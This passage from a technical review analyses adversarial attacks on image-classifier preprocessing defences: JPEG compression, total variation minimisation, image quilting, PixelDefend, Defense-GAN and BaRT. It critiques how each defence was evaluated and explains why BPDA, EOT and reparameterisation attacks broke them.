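At the smallest budget, the attack designed for quality 25 hardly affected a classifier without compression. The attack on all four settings worked against each of them, but at quality 25 it left the classifier more than twice as accurate as the specialised attack did. With three times the budget, this gap was much smaller.

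Forcing a chosen label is harder. At ε = 7/255, an attack that ignored JPEG succeeded on 99.2% of images without compression but on only 0.1% at quality 25. The combined attack succeeded on 69.1% at quality 25, compared with 64.5% for an attack designed for that setting alone. The paper's headline figure, a success rate up to 691 times higher, comes from comparing the combined attack's 69.1% with the 0.1% of the attack that ignored JPEG. At ε = 9/255, the combined attack succeeded on 82.9% to 98.5% of images, depending on the setting. All the tests used settings that were part of the combination, so they don't show how well the attack works at other settings, such as quality 60.

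In the table, the attack designed for JPEG quality 50 also worked at quality 75, where it left only 6.5% accuracy, but it failed at quality 25, where it left 45.9%. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) is therefore too general in stating that adversarial examples made for quality 50 fail at quality 75.

An attacker can also try to find out the target's JPEG quality setting. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos query the target once per image and search for a suitable quality. With a fixed setting, their attack succeeded on 66.4% of images when the target used quality 80, but only 13.1% at quality 70 and 11.5% at 90. With the search, it succeeded on 64% to 66% at all three, but the average distortion nearly doubled.

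The attacker can also avoid fine patterns, since the table entries for coarse ones are small at most settings. Zhang and colleagues compute their gradients on adversarially trained networks, which respond more to coarse patterns. In *Improving the JPEG-Resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) halve the image's width and height at every step, change the small version and enlarge it again. In a transfer attack that tried to pass one person off as another, this raised the success rate on one face-recognition network from 22.9% to 33.9% at quality 25. It also raised the rate from 40.3% to 56.3% without compression, so part of the benefit comes from better transfer between networks.

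### Protecting photographs

People who post photographs online may want an adversarial change to survive compression. DreamBooth, which adapts an image generator to a particular person, needs only four to eight pictures and can be used to make deepfakes. Protective tools alter photographs slightly so that a generator trained on them learns the person's appearance poorly, but social networks usually compress uploads at a quality the user doesn't control.

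*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses straight-through rounding to make its protection survive JPEG compression. The attack takes 200 steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each step averages the gradient over four random transformations, most of which include JPEG. The JPEG quality starts at 95, and its range widens to 50–95 over the first half of the run, because strong compression at the start made the optimisation unstable.

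The paper claims to be the first to make adversarial changes robust to JPEG by passing gradients through the compression, but Shin and Song did this nine years earlier. *TAFIM* (2021) also tested protective changes to face photographs with several approximations of JPEG's rounding, and *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) trained a network with a differentiable JPEG layer to make adversarial images for social media.

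The straight-through layer also doesn't do quite what the paper suggests. The paper's description of it leaves out colour averaging, so by the algebra above, the layer's derivative is that of the identity, apart from any clipping. The backward pass therefore carries no information about which frequencies survive, and the optimiser gets that information only from the compressed images on the forward pass. Fardin and colleagues report that the gradient shrank from about 10⁹ at quality 90 to 10⁴ at quality 50, and attribute this to heavier quantisation. But the layer multiplies the gradient by 1 at every quality, so it can't cause this drop directly.

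The main result is a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3%, compared with about 35% at the start. The rate is calculated by multiplying the cosine similarity between the change to the image before and after compression by the ratio of their lengths (capped at 1), then taking the square root. The product is about 0.83 before the square root. The rate doesn't measure whether the change still protects anyone after compression.

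The paper estimates protection by measuring an image generator's error, or loss, when it removes noise from the altered photographs. A higher loss should mean better protection. At quality 75, MetaCloak-JPEG had a loss of 0.303, compared with 0.171 for PhotoGuard, an older tool, and 0.185 for unprotected photographs. It had the highest loss at all nine settings tested, but at quality 60 its lead over PhotoGuard was only 0.016, with standard deviations of about 0.13. The loss for unprotected photographs also varied between 0.12 and 0.24 with no clear trend, which suggests the measure is noisy.

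Fardin and colleagues used four photographs in the experiment and did not train DreamBooth on the protected images to see what it would generate. They also have not compared the method with and without straight-through rounding, so the surrogate's contribution is unknown. The table of losses still has a drafting note beneath it to fill in the exact numbers.

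## Total variance minimisation and image quilting

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression always produce the same output from the same image. Guo and colleagues expected two other defences, which use random numbers, to be stronger. Total variance minimisation (more often called total variation minimisation) rebuilds an image from a random half of its pixel values, and image quilting rebuilds it from small pieces of other photographs.

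### Rebuilding an image from half its values

Total variance minimisation starts by dropping each colour value in the image x with a probability of 0.5. It then looks for a complete image z that stays close to the surviving values and is otherwise as smooth as possible:

minimise over z: ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M holds a 1 for every surviving value and a 0 for every dropped one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term therefore measures how far z departs from the surviving values and ignores the rest. The second term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns in each colour channel:

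TV(z) = Σ over channels [ Σᵢ ‖rowᵢ − rowᵢ₋₁‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖columnⱼ − columnⱼ₋₁‖₂ ]

The constant λ, set to 0.03, controls the weight given to smoothness. The objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The formula printed in the paper has M the wrong way round, so it compares z with the dropped values. Guo and colleagues' released code, *adversarial image defenses*, compares z with the surviving values. The difference has no practical effect at a drop rate of 0.5, because either version uses a random half of the image.

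Suppose a strip of six pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and an attacker changes them to 0.23, 0.17, 0.23, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.77. The jumps between neighbours now add up to 0.78. If the defence drops the second, fifth and sixth values, the smoothest strip that agrees with the remaining ones is 0.23, 0.23, 0.23, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.77, whose jumps add up to only 0.54. The defence has removed the attacker's zigzag and kept the edge in the middle, but the left half is still 0.03 too bright and the right half 0.03 too dark. If the attacker had aimed for that smoother change from the start, the defence would have removed almost none of it.

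### Rebuilding an image from clean patches

Image quilting began as a technique for synthesising textures. As a defence, it works as follows.

1. In advance, collect a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean ImageNet training images.
2. Divide the incoming image into overlapping patches of the same size.
3. For each patch, find the K most similar patches in the database, comparing all 75 colour values.
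4. Choose one of the K at random and put it in place of the original.
5. Where neighbouring patches overlap, join them along the line where they differ least, so that no hard edges appear.

In the released code, patches overlap by two pixels, so a 224 × 224 pixel image needs 73 × 73 = 5,329 patches. With K = 10, the defence can turn one image into up to 10⁵³²⁹ different images.

The main appeal of image quilting is that its output contains no pixel the attacker has touched. But the attacker still influences which clean patches appear. If an adversarial change makes a piece of sky slightly brighter, the nearest patches in the database will tend to be slightly brighter too.

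### The case for non-differentiable, random defences

Guo and colleagues argued that a transformation works in practice only if the attacker can't build it into the attack. They expected median filtering, for example, to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They concluded that a strong defence should be non-differentiable and random.

Their two preferred defences meet both conditions. Total variance minimisation solves an optimisation problem that changes with every random choice of pixels. Quilting selects patches from a list, which has no useful derivative, and joining the patches makes it harder still to find a smooth approximation. Because of the randomness, the attacker needs a change that works for the whole range of images the defence might produce.

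They even counted differentiability as a disadvantage of adversarial training, because ordinary gradient attacks work on an adversarially trained network. But a missing derivative makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

The argument about randomness is also weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues support it by citing work on universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network when added to most photographs. If one change can work across unrelated photographs, it is unsurprising that one can work across many reconstructions of the same photograph.

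### Results on ImageNet

The experiments used a ResNet-50 network that classified 76% of unaltered images correctly. Guo and colleagues attacked it with a single gradient step, repeated gradient steps, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They measured the size of each change to an image as the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the ℓ2 length of the image.

The first experiments used adversarial images made for the ordinary network and transformed just before classification. With total variance minimisation or quilting, the network classified 30% to 40% of them correctly. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops raised this to 40% to 60%, probably because the network had seen random crops during training. Quilting gave almost the same accuracy however strong the attack was, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

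Retraining the network on transformed images helped a great deal. With the same adversarial images, quilting then stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks, even at sizes close to 0.08. Guo and colleagues call this transfer attack a black-box test because the attacker had the weights of the original network but not those of the retrained one. In both of these tests they used K = 1, so quilting always chose the nearest patch, and its best results did not depend on choosing patches at random.

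In the gray-box test, they attacked the retrained networks directly, but still without the transformation. The table shows accuracy at a size of 0.06 with K = 10.

| Attack | Quilting, original network's weights | Quilting, retrained network's weights | Total variance minimisation, retrained network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07% | 69.66% | 66.29% |
| Single step | 65.45% | 39.55% | 31.37% |
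| Iterated | 65.59% | 33.22% | 40.99% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 34.54% | 44.69% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.11% | 30.51% | 48.41% |

Giving the attacker the right weights was enough to cut quilting's accuracy under attack from about 65% to between 31% and 40%. Total variance minimisation held up better. Random cropping reached 49.52% against the single-step attack, which is the source of the paper's "up to 50%" figure.

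In the last column, the single-step attack did the most damage, although it is normally the weakest of the four. The other three fit their changes more closely to the network, but here they did so using untransformed images, so their changes probably lost more of their effect when the defence smoothed the image. If so, the higher figures for those three attacks are due to a mismatch between attack and target rather than to robustness.

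The same problem affects a comparison with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for several other networks. DeepFool reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.84%, and Guo and colleagues describe their defences as 18 to 24 times more robust. But the attacker had full knowledge of that network and didn't know about the transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their defences.

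### The missing test

None of these experiments involved an attacker who knew about the transformation. But in their introduction, Guo and colleagues say they aim for a defence that stays effective when the attacker has information about it. They criticise other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They also state that a complex, non-differentiable and possibly random transformation is difficult to attack even for someone who knows both it and the classifier.

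The gap was easy to miss because of the terminology. Their gray-box attacker knew the network but not the defence, yet the paper calls this setting "white-box" in one place, as does the released code. Wiyatno and colleagues later pointed out that, before the two defences were broken, nobody had evaluated them against an attacker who adapts to them.

Guo and colleagues left attacks designed for their defences to future work, but *adversarial image defenses* contains the beginnings of one. Its version of the Carlini–Wagner attack has options to crop the image at random, drop random pixels while computing gradients, and favour smooth changes, which are most likely to survive total variance minimisation. All three options are off by default, and the paper's description of the attack doesn't include them.

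### The attack with the identity and random draws

Athalye and colleagues ran the missing test a few months later. They combined EOT with BPDA, using the identity as the surrogate. With BPDA, the attacker does not have to differentiate through the smoothing or the search for patches. With EOT, the attacker can estimate the average gradient from a sample of the 10⁵³²⁹ possible quilted images rather than all of them.

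The evaluation used 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images, each assigned a random target class. Causing a specific misclassification is harder than causing any error, but it is more informative on ImageNet, where mistaking one breed of dog for another hardly matters. Before this attack, the strongest defences kept accuracy above 60% at a perturbation size of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered. The new attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the same size.

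Athalye and colleagues give two root-mean-square figures for this budget, 0.005 and 0.05, and the constants in the released code support the smaller one. ImageNet's three colour channels have means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The squares of these six numbers add up to three times the mean squared value, which is therefore 0.254, and its square root is 0.504. One per cent of that is 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. A root-mean-square change of 0.05 would have a size of about 0.1, which is larger than the attacks Guo and colleagues reported.

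The code also lists a single gradient step of 0.07 as having a size of about 0.06, but on a scale from 0 to 1 that step would have a size of 0.14. Guo and colleagues may therefore have measured sizes after standardising the images (subtracting the channel means and dividing by the standard deviations). On that measure, a change of 0.005 has a size of about 0.02 instead of 0.01. This is still a third of the size used in the table above, so the attack succeeded with a small change on either measure.

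Athalye and colleagues report that they could bypass each of the five defences separately, but they don't say which was strongest. They used a standard Inception-v3 network and give no separate figure for networks retrained on transformed images, which had produced Guo and colleagues' best results. Retraining doesn't stop BPDA from working, since the attacker can take gradients through a retrained network just as easily, but it might increase the budget needed.

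### Why the identity works on a visibly different image

Image quilting visibly changes a photograph, and total variance minimisation blurs fine textures, so the condition g(x) ≈ x holds only loosely. But the attack depends on how the output changes when the input changes. For example, a transformation could add the same large pattern to every image and still have a derivative of exactly 1. The attacker accounts for the visible difference by running the real defence on the forward pass and computing the classifier's gradient at the rebuilt image.

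For total variance minimisation, part of the match is exact. Suppose that the attacker adds a constant c to every value in the image and the defence drops the same pixels as before. Adding c to the old solution z leaves both terms of the objective unchanged, so

g(x + c) = g(x) + c

apart from any clipping of values to the valid range. The identity is thus exactly right for a uniform change. It should be nearly right for changes that vary slowly across the image, such as the brighter left half in the example with six pixels. It is wrong for a fine zigzag, most of which the defence removes.

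Quilting resembles rounding, but it rounds whole patches instead of single values, and the million patches in the database are the permitted levels. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which patches are chosen, so the derivative is zero. A somewhat larger change moves some patches closer to a different database entry, and the output jumps. As with bit-depth reduction, the output still roughly follows the input over larger changes, provided that the database contains suitable patches for every direction of change. This is easiest for overall brightness and colour, which vary widely among patches of sky, skin or grass.

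So the identity gives good directions for smooth changes and poor ones for fine detail. Whether this is enough depends on whether smooth changes can fool a classifier. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested this on an undefended ResNet-50 in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018). They restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to wave patterns with periods of at least 16 pixels, which are close to a plain shift in colour across a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. This left 2,352 adjustable numbers out of 150,528. The attack still succeeded on every image, with a root-mean-square change about 1.6 times as large as without the restriction.

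Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, reached a similar conclusion for other defences. They tested adversarially trained ImageNet models and the winning entries of a 2017 competition, and found that attacks improved significantly only when restricted to changes that vary slowly across the image. The defences had made the models less vulnerable to fine patterns but not much less vulnerable to smooth ones.

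This probably explains why the 2018 attack succeeded, though Athalye and colleagues did not analyse which frequencies their changes used. The identity also passes on gradients for fine detail, so the attack must have used some of its perturbation budget on changes that the defence erased. The attack worked without a closer surrogate for total variance minimisation, which would blur the gradient, or at least set it to zero for the dropped pixels.

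### How much the defender can keep secret

The 2018 attack assumed a more knowledgeable attacker than the original experiments did. Guo and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the attacker doesn't know about the transformation, while Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers. Judged by those experiments, the claim by Athalye and colleagues to have kept to each paper's original assumptions is too strong here. Their attack doesn't contradict the accuracies that Guo and colleagues measured.

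It does contradict the broader claim that the defences are hard to attack even when the attacker knows them. Guo and colleagues based that claim on the defences' randomness and lack of a derivative, but neither prevented the attack. Their evaluation could not have supported the claim because it only tested attackers who did not know about the defences.

The gray-box assumption also has a practical difficulty. It requires an attacker who has obtained the weights of a network trained on quilted images but does not know that the system quilts its images. The preprocessing code normally runs alongside the network, so an attacker who steals the weights will often get the code too. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender might keep some things secret, but think a convincing evaluation should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to submit images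 and see the answers.

The objection is harder to dismiss if it is limited to attackers who don't know every detail of the quilting process. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues added a footnote saying that quilting might be stronger in that case. The defender could, for example, publish the method but keep the patch database secret, like a cryptographic key. That would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the defender can replace the database if it leaks. Replacing it could take a lot of computation if the network needs retraining, because the training images would have to be quilted again. Quilting is so slow that the released code transforms those images in advance.

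Neither team tested a secret database, so how much it would help is unknown. An attacker could build a substitute database from public photographs and quilt with it on the forward pass. The identity surrogate needs no information about the patches, so the only error would be that the attacker computes the gradient at a slightly wrong point. Quilting with K = 10 already forces the attacker to find changes that work for many choices of patches, and averaging over several substitute databases would extend this approach. But attacks on JPEG became much weaker when they assumed the wrong quality setting and the budget was small, so a secret database might at least increase the size of the change an attacker needs.

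The most direct evidence on secrecy comes from the simpler defences. Guo, Frank and Weinberger attacked a ResNet-50 protected by JPEG at quality 75 or by 3-bit rounding, using only whether the predicted label had changed. Their attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. With ordinary random noise, the attack made no progress against either defence. With smooth noise, it reduced the average root-mean-square change to about 0.03 after 30,000 queries, without using any information about which transformation the defender had applied. They did not try it on total variance minimisation or quilting. Those defences have random outputs, so deciding each step from a single answer would sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

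## PixelDefend and Defense-GAN: projecting images onto a generative model

Image quilting rebuilds a picture from a stock of clean patches, while PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, a neural network that has learned what clean images look like. PixelDefend changes the incoming image to make it more probable under the model, and Defense-GAN replaces it with the closest image it can find among those the model can produce. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

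### Choosing the most probable values

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the ones before it. It assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values, and the probability of the whole image is the product

p(X) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Adversarial images turned out to be much less probable than clean ones, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Song and colleagues therefore wanted to replace each image with the most probable one nearby. An exact search would take far too long, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the image less probable. PixelDefend uses a greedy method:

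1. Take the next colour value x, starting at the top left.
2. Run the PixelCNN on the image, in which all earlier values have already been replaced.
3. Replace x with the most probable value between x − 16 and x + 16, on the 0–255 scale.
4. Repeat until the end of the image.

The limit of 16 is twice the usual attack budget, so the original clean image is always among the candidates. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend lowered a normally trained network's clean accuracy from 92% to about 85%. At ε = 0.031, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. The best combination, which reached 70%, used a network trained on single-step adversarial examples and left images unchanged if their probability under the generative model was already high enough.

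As Uesato and colleagues point out, the successful attacks in this evaluation were transfer attacks, made on the classifier without the purifier.

### Three reasons not to expect an attack

Song and colleagues also considered attacks on the purifier and classifier together. They gave three reasons why adversarial examples for the whole system should be hard to find, and later work undermined all three.

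The PixelDefend paper reports trying an attack that differentiates through the purifier. PixelDefend sets an image's 3,072 values one after another, so a differentiable version of it is an extremely deep network. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged after about six minutes per image. This shows only that the exact gradient is useless, and BPDA doesn't need it. Each BPDA step takes little longer than one run of the purifier, which takes about 0.3 seconds per image.

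Second, they had found that gradient descent could not maximise the image's probability. Uesato and colleagues got it to work by describing each value's probabilities with a smooth curve instead of 256 separate numbers.

Their third reason was that the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, so a change that fools the classifier should rarely also make the image more probable. Uesato and colleagues tested this on a detector that rejects improbable images. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples. When they changed the attack to also increase the image's probability, the detector caught none, and the adversarial images were more probable than the originals.

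### The identity surrogate against PixelDefend

Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with identity BPDA. Their version of the defence used PixelCNN++, a successor to PixelCNN for which a trained model was available. Accuracy fell from 95% on clean images to 9% at ε = 0.031. Uesato and colleagues measured a similar accuracy with their gradient-free attack.

Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone. Song and colleagues reported 70% accuracy for a network that had 0% at this budget without PixelDefend, so all of that accuracy came from PixelDefend.

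The greedy rule helps to explain why the identity works. Suppose that the probabilities for a colour value have a single peak at m. The purifier then returns

g(x) = min( max( m, x − 16 ), x + 16 )

If x is 120 and m is 128, the output is 128. Raising x to 126 leaves the output at 128, so the slope is 0. If x is 120 and m is 150, the output is 136, the highest value allowed. Raising x to 126 then raises the output to 142, so the slope is 1, the same as the identity's. The peak m also depends on earlier values in the image, so brightening a whole region can shift the peaks within it. The identity doesn't account for this dependence, but it probably still gives a useful direction for smooth changes, as it does for total variance minimisation.

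### Searching a generator's inputs

Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained the generator on clean images and expected it to be unable to reproduce adversarial noise. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and gives G(z) to the classifier. It runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points and keeps the closest image.

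On MNIST, the four classifiers tested had accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack with Defense-GAN, and between 3.2% and 14.1% without it. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the search, because an attacker has to pass the gradient back through every step. They also concluded that longer searches increase robustness, because one classifier's accuracy under a single-step attack was 98.8% with 200 search steps but 94.7% with 25. However, the attack may have had little to do with that difference, because short searches also reconstruct images poorly. With 25 steps, another classifier in the paper got only 92.7% of clean images right.

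There were two signs that the attacks were failing. First, the Carlini–Wagner attack did not always succeed, although it has no limit on the size of the change and should eventually fool any classifier. Second, on Fashion-MNIST, a direct single-step attack left one classifier with 87.9% accuracy, while examples transferred from another network left it with 47.9% under the same limit on the size of the change. Thermometer encoding had shown the same pattern.

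### Differentiating through the search

Each step of the search is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖²

where η is the step size. An attacker who wants the exact gradient needs Dₜ, the derivative of zₜ with respect to the image x. Let Jₜ be the derivative of the generator at zₜ, and Hₜ the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to z. Differentiating the search step gives

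Dₜ₊₁ = (I − η·Hₜ) · Dₜ + 2η·Jₜᵀ

This takes a lot of computation because it involves second derivatives, and the attacker has to store or recompute every step. It can also be unstable, because the factors I − η·Hₜ multiply from step to step. If they are smaller than 1, the contributions of early steps vanish. This is harmless if the search has converged, because the later steps then give the right derivative. But the squared distance can curve downwards, which makes some factors larger than 1, and the early contributions can then outweigh all the others.

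BPDA with the identity skips this calculation, so it can help even when all the derivatives exist. *PurSAMERE* uses it partly for this reason, since its purifier also contains an optimisation loop. Many later defences have much shorter loops, though. Of the nine defences examined in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), five use gradient descent, with 1 to 40 steps. Exact gradients can work better when they are practical to compute. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that attacking with exact gradients reduced the accuracy of a purifier called ADP to 33.48%, far below what its designers had measured with BPDA.

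An attacker can also lose the exact gradient by accident. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another purifier with an optimisation loop, warns that software may by default treat the gradient inside the loop as a constant. The formula above then reduces to Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ. Defense-GAN starts from random values of z that don't depend on the image, so the derivative stays at zero and PGD never moves. If a purifier starts from the image itself, the derivative stays at 1, and the attacker is unknowingly using identity BPDA. Averaging over random draws with EOT doesn't restore the missing terms.

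### Adversarial examples among the generator's images

Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterisation against an idealised Defense-GAN, whose search would return any image made by G unchanged. The attacker adjusts z instead of the pixels:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The term ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c sets its weight. The gradient passes through the generator only once, and does not pass through the defence's search.

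The attack succeeded on every image, using 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute. The average change had an ℓ2 length of about 2.1, compared with the 1.45 needed to fool the undefended classifier. A generator trained only on clean digits can produce adversarial examples close to real digits, so even a perfect search would not make the classifier robust.

These images did not fool the actual defence, whose inexact search shifts them slightly. An attack that minimises the change to an image tends to end just past the point where the label flips, so a slight shift can undo the flip.

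### Why BPDA left 55%

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defence with identity BPDA, as they had done with PixelDefend. The attack reduced accuracy only to 55%, even with a normalised distortion of up to 0.0051. On MNIST, normalised distortion is the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the number of pixels, 784, so this limit corresponds to a length of 4.0. That is nearly three times the average length needed without the defence.

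The identity is a worse match for Defense-GAN than for PixelDefend. The generator's images form a surface with at most as many dimensions as z, far fewer than 784. The search removes any part of a change to the image that points away from this surface.

For example, suppose that images have two pixels and the generator can only produce images whose two pixels are equal. The generated image closest to (a, b) then has both pixels equal to the average of a and b. If the classifier's gradient at that image is (1, −0.4), BPDA with the identity approximation uses it unchanged. PGD uses only the signs, so it raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. The average stays the same and the attack makes no progress. With the exact gradient, (0.3, 0.3), PGD would raise both pixels.

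Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN with an ℓ2 attack, which takes the size of each gradient entry into account. In the example, such an attack makes progress, but it needs a change about 2.5 times as large as an attack that follows the exact gradient.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, argue that Defense-GAN's true gradient is very small almost everywhere, because many images share the same closest generated image. This is true for changes to an image that point away from the surface of generated images, but not for changes along it. In the example, raising both pixels by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. They also list Defense-GAN's accuracy under BPDA as 26.61% on Fashion-MNIST, much lower than on MNIST.

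BPDA broke Defense-GAN on 45% of images, but its failure on the other 55% does not prove that the defence is robust on them. *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (2019) nevertheless attributes the 55% to Defense-GAN not relying on obfuscated gradients. A poor surrogate was the more likely explanation, because reparameterisation had succeeded against an ideal search. In a 2018 conference talk, Carlini presented Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for other researchers because his team had broken it "only partially".

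### The attack that broke Defense-GAN

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, solved this problem in a 2019 revision of their paper. They also searched among the generator's images, but looked for one that would still fool the classifier after a small shift:

maximise over z: average over τ of M( G(z) + σ·τ/‖τ‖ ), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖/784 ≤ 0.0051

M is the highest score of any wrong class minus the correct class's score, τ is random noise, and σ sets its length. Averaging over 100 draws of noise at each step is a form of EOT and compensates for the defence's inexact search. The attack can also use the whole budget of 4.0 to move well past the point where the label changes.

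The table compares the attacks on the real defence on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues had used many more search steps than the original design.

| Attack | Defence's search | Largest normalised change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, by Samangouei and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 starts | No limit | 91.6–98.9% |
| Identity BPDA | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 0.0051 | 55% |
| Generated images with noise | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 0.0051 | 3% |
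| Generated images with noise | 200 steps, 10 starts | 0.0051 | 5% |

The original settings needed more noise because a search of only 200 steps can return quite different images from one run to the next. Jalal and colleagues tried six noise lengths between 1 and 3.5 for each image, but only one, 0.5, for the longer search. Almost all of the 55% accuracy under BPDA was therefore due to the weakness of the attack rather than the strength of the defence.

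## Random chains of transformations (BaRT)

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies many simple preprocessors in a row, unlike PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which each rely on a single elaborate one. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) asked whether transformations that fail separately could form a strong defence together.

BaRT has 25 transformations in ten groups, which include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour shifts, contrast changes and denoising. For each image, the defence picks k groups at random, takes one transformation from each and applies them in random order. The strength of each transformation is also random. For example, JPEG quality varies between 55 and 95, and when the defence crops an image, it removes 10 to 50 pixels from each edge and enlarges the rest to the original size.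 The classifier is a ResNet-50 trained further on transformed images.

With k = 10, BaRT uses every group once. The groups can be applied in 3.6 million orders, with 672 ways to choose one transformation from each, which gives about 2.4 billion chains before counting the random strengths. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that having so many chains makes EOT difficult, because the attacker needs many samples to estimate the average gradient. But the number needed depends on how much the gradients vary, not on how many chains exist. EOT worked against image quilting, which can produce up to 10⁵³²⁹ images from one photograph.

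### The ImageNet results

Raff and colleagues first confirmed that they could defeat each transformation separately. They then attacked the chains using PGD with BPDA and EOT, averaging up to 40 random draws per step. The table shows the results from NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

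| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

The paper's headline claim of a 24-fold improvement comes from comparing 36% with 1.5%. The network that scored 1.5% is a weak baseline because it was trained on single-step adversarial examples, which gives little protection against PGD.

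Attacks that tried to force a chosen label never succeeded against ten transformations. NVIDIA also considers the amount of computation needed to attack BaRT an advantage of the defence, since running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on its DGX hardware.

### Training a surrogate network

Some of the transformations have no useful derivative, so Raff and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each one. Each network has six convolutional layers, which compute a pixel's new value from a small square of pixels around it. The network receives the image, every pixel's coordinates and the transformation's random settings, such as the JPEG quality, so it can imitate its transformation at any strength.

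Let t(x; θ) be the real transformation with random settings θ, and s(x; θ) the surrogate. Training looks for the surrogate weights that

minimise Σᵢ E_θ ‖ s(xᵢ; θ) − t(xᵢ; θ) ‖₂

where the xᵢ are images that no other transformation has altered. During the attack, the gradient passes back through the surrogates in reverse order.

The formula compares only outputs, and functions with approximately equal outputs need not have approximately equal gradients, as the earlier example of a tiny, rapid wave showed. NVIDIA nevertheless explains the method by saying that one should expect the gradients to be approximately equal if the functions are.

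### Comparing surrogates with exact gradients

Many of BaRT's transformations, such as blurring and cropping, can be differentiated exactly. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (a co-inventor of BPDA) used this to test the surrogates. BaRT's code and weights were not public, so they rebuilt the defence with advice from its designers. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and chains of ten transformations. The attack took 40 steps with EOT at ε = 16/255.

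| Gradient used | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained surrogates | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, trained surrogates elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

The last column is the clearest test because the exact gradient is available for every step. Trained surrogates left accuracy 39 points higher than exact gradients did, so most of the apparent robustness came from the surrogates. The attack was also weaker with them than with the identity, which needs no training.

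"Exact" is not strictly accurate for JPEG compression and colour reduction. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the rounding in both with Shin and Song's smoother version on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, which changes the defence slightly. The "trained surrogates" attack also used the identity function for a few transformations.

### Why a good imitation can have poor derivatives

Sitawarin and colleagues use cropping to illustrate the problem. Five of the surrogate's layers cover two pixels in each direction and the sixth covers one, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels up to 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 pixels away, but real crops move pixels much further.

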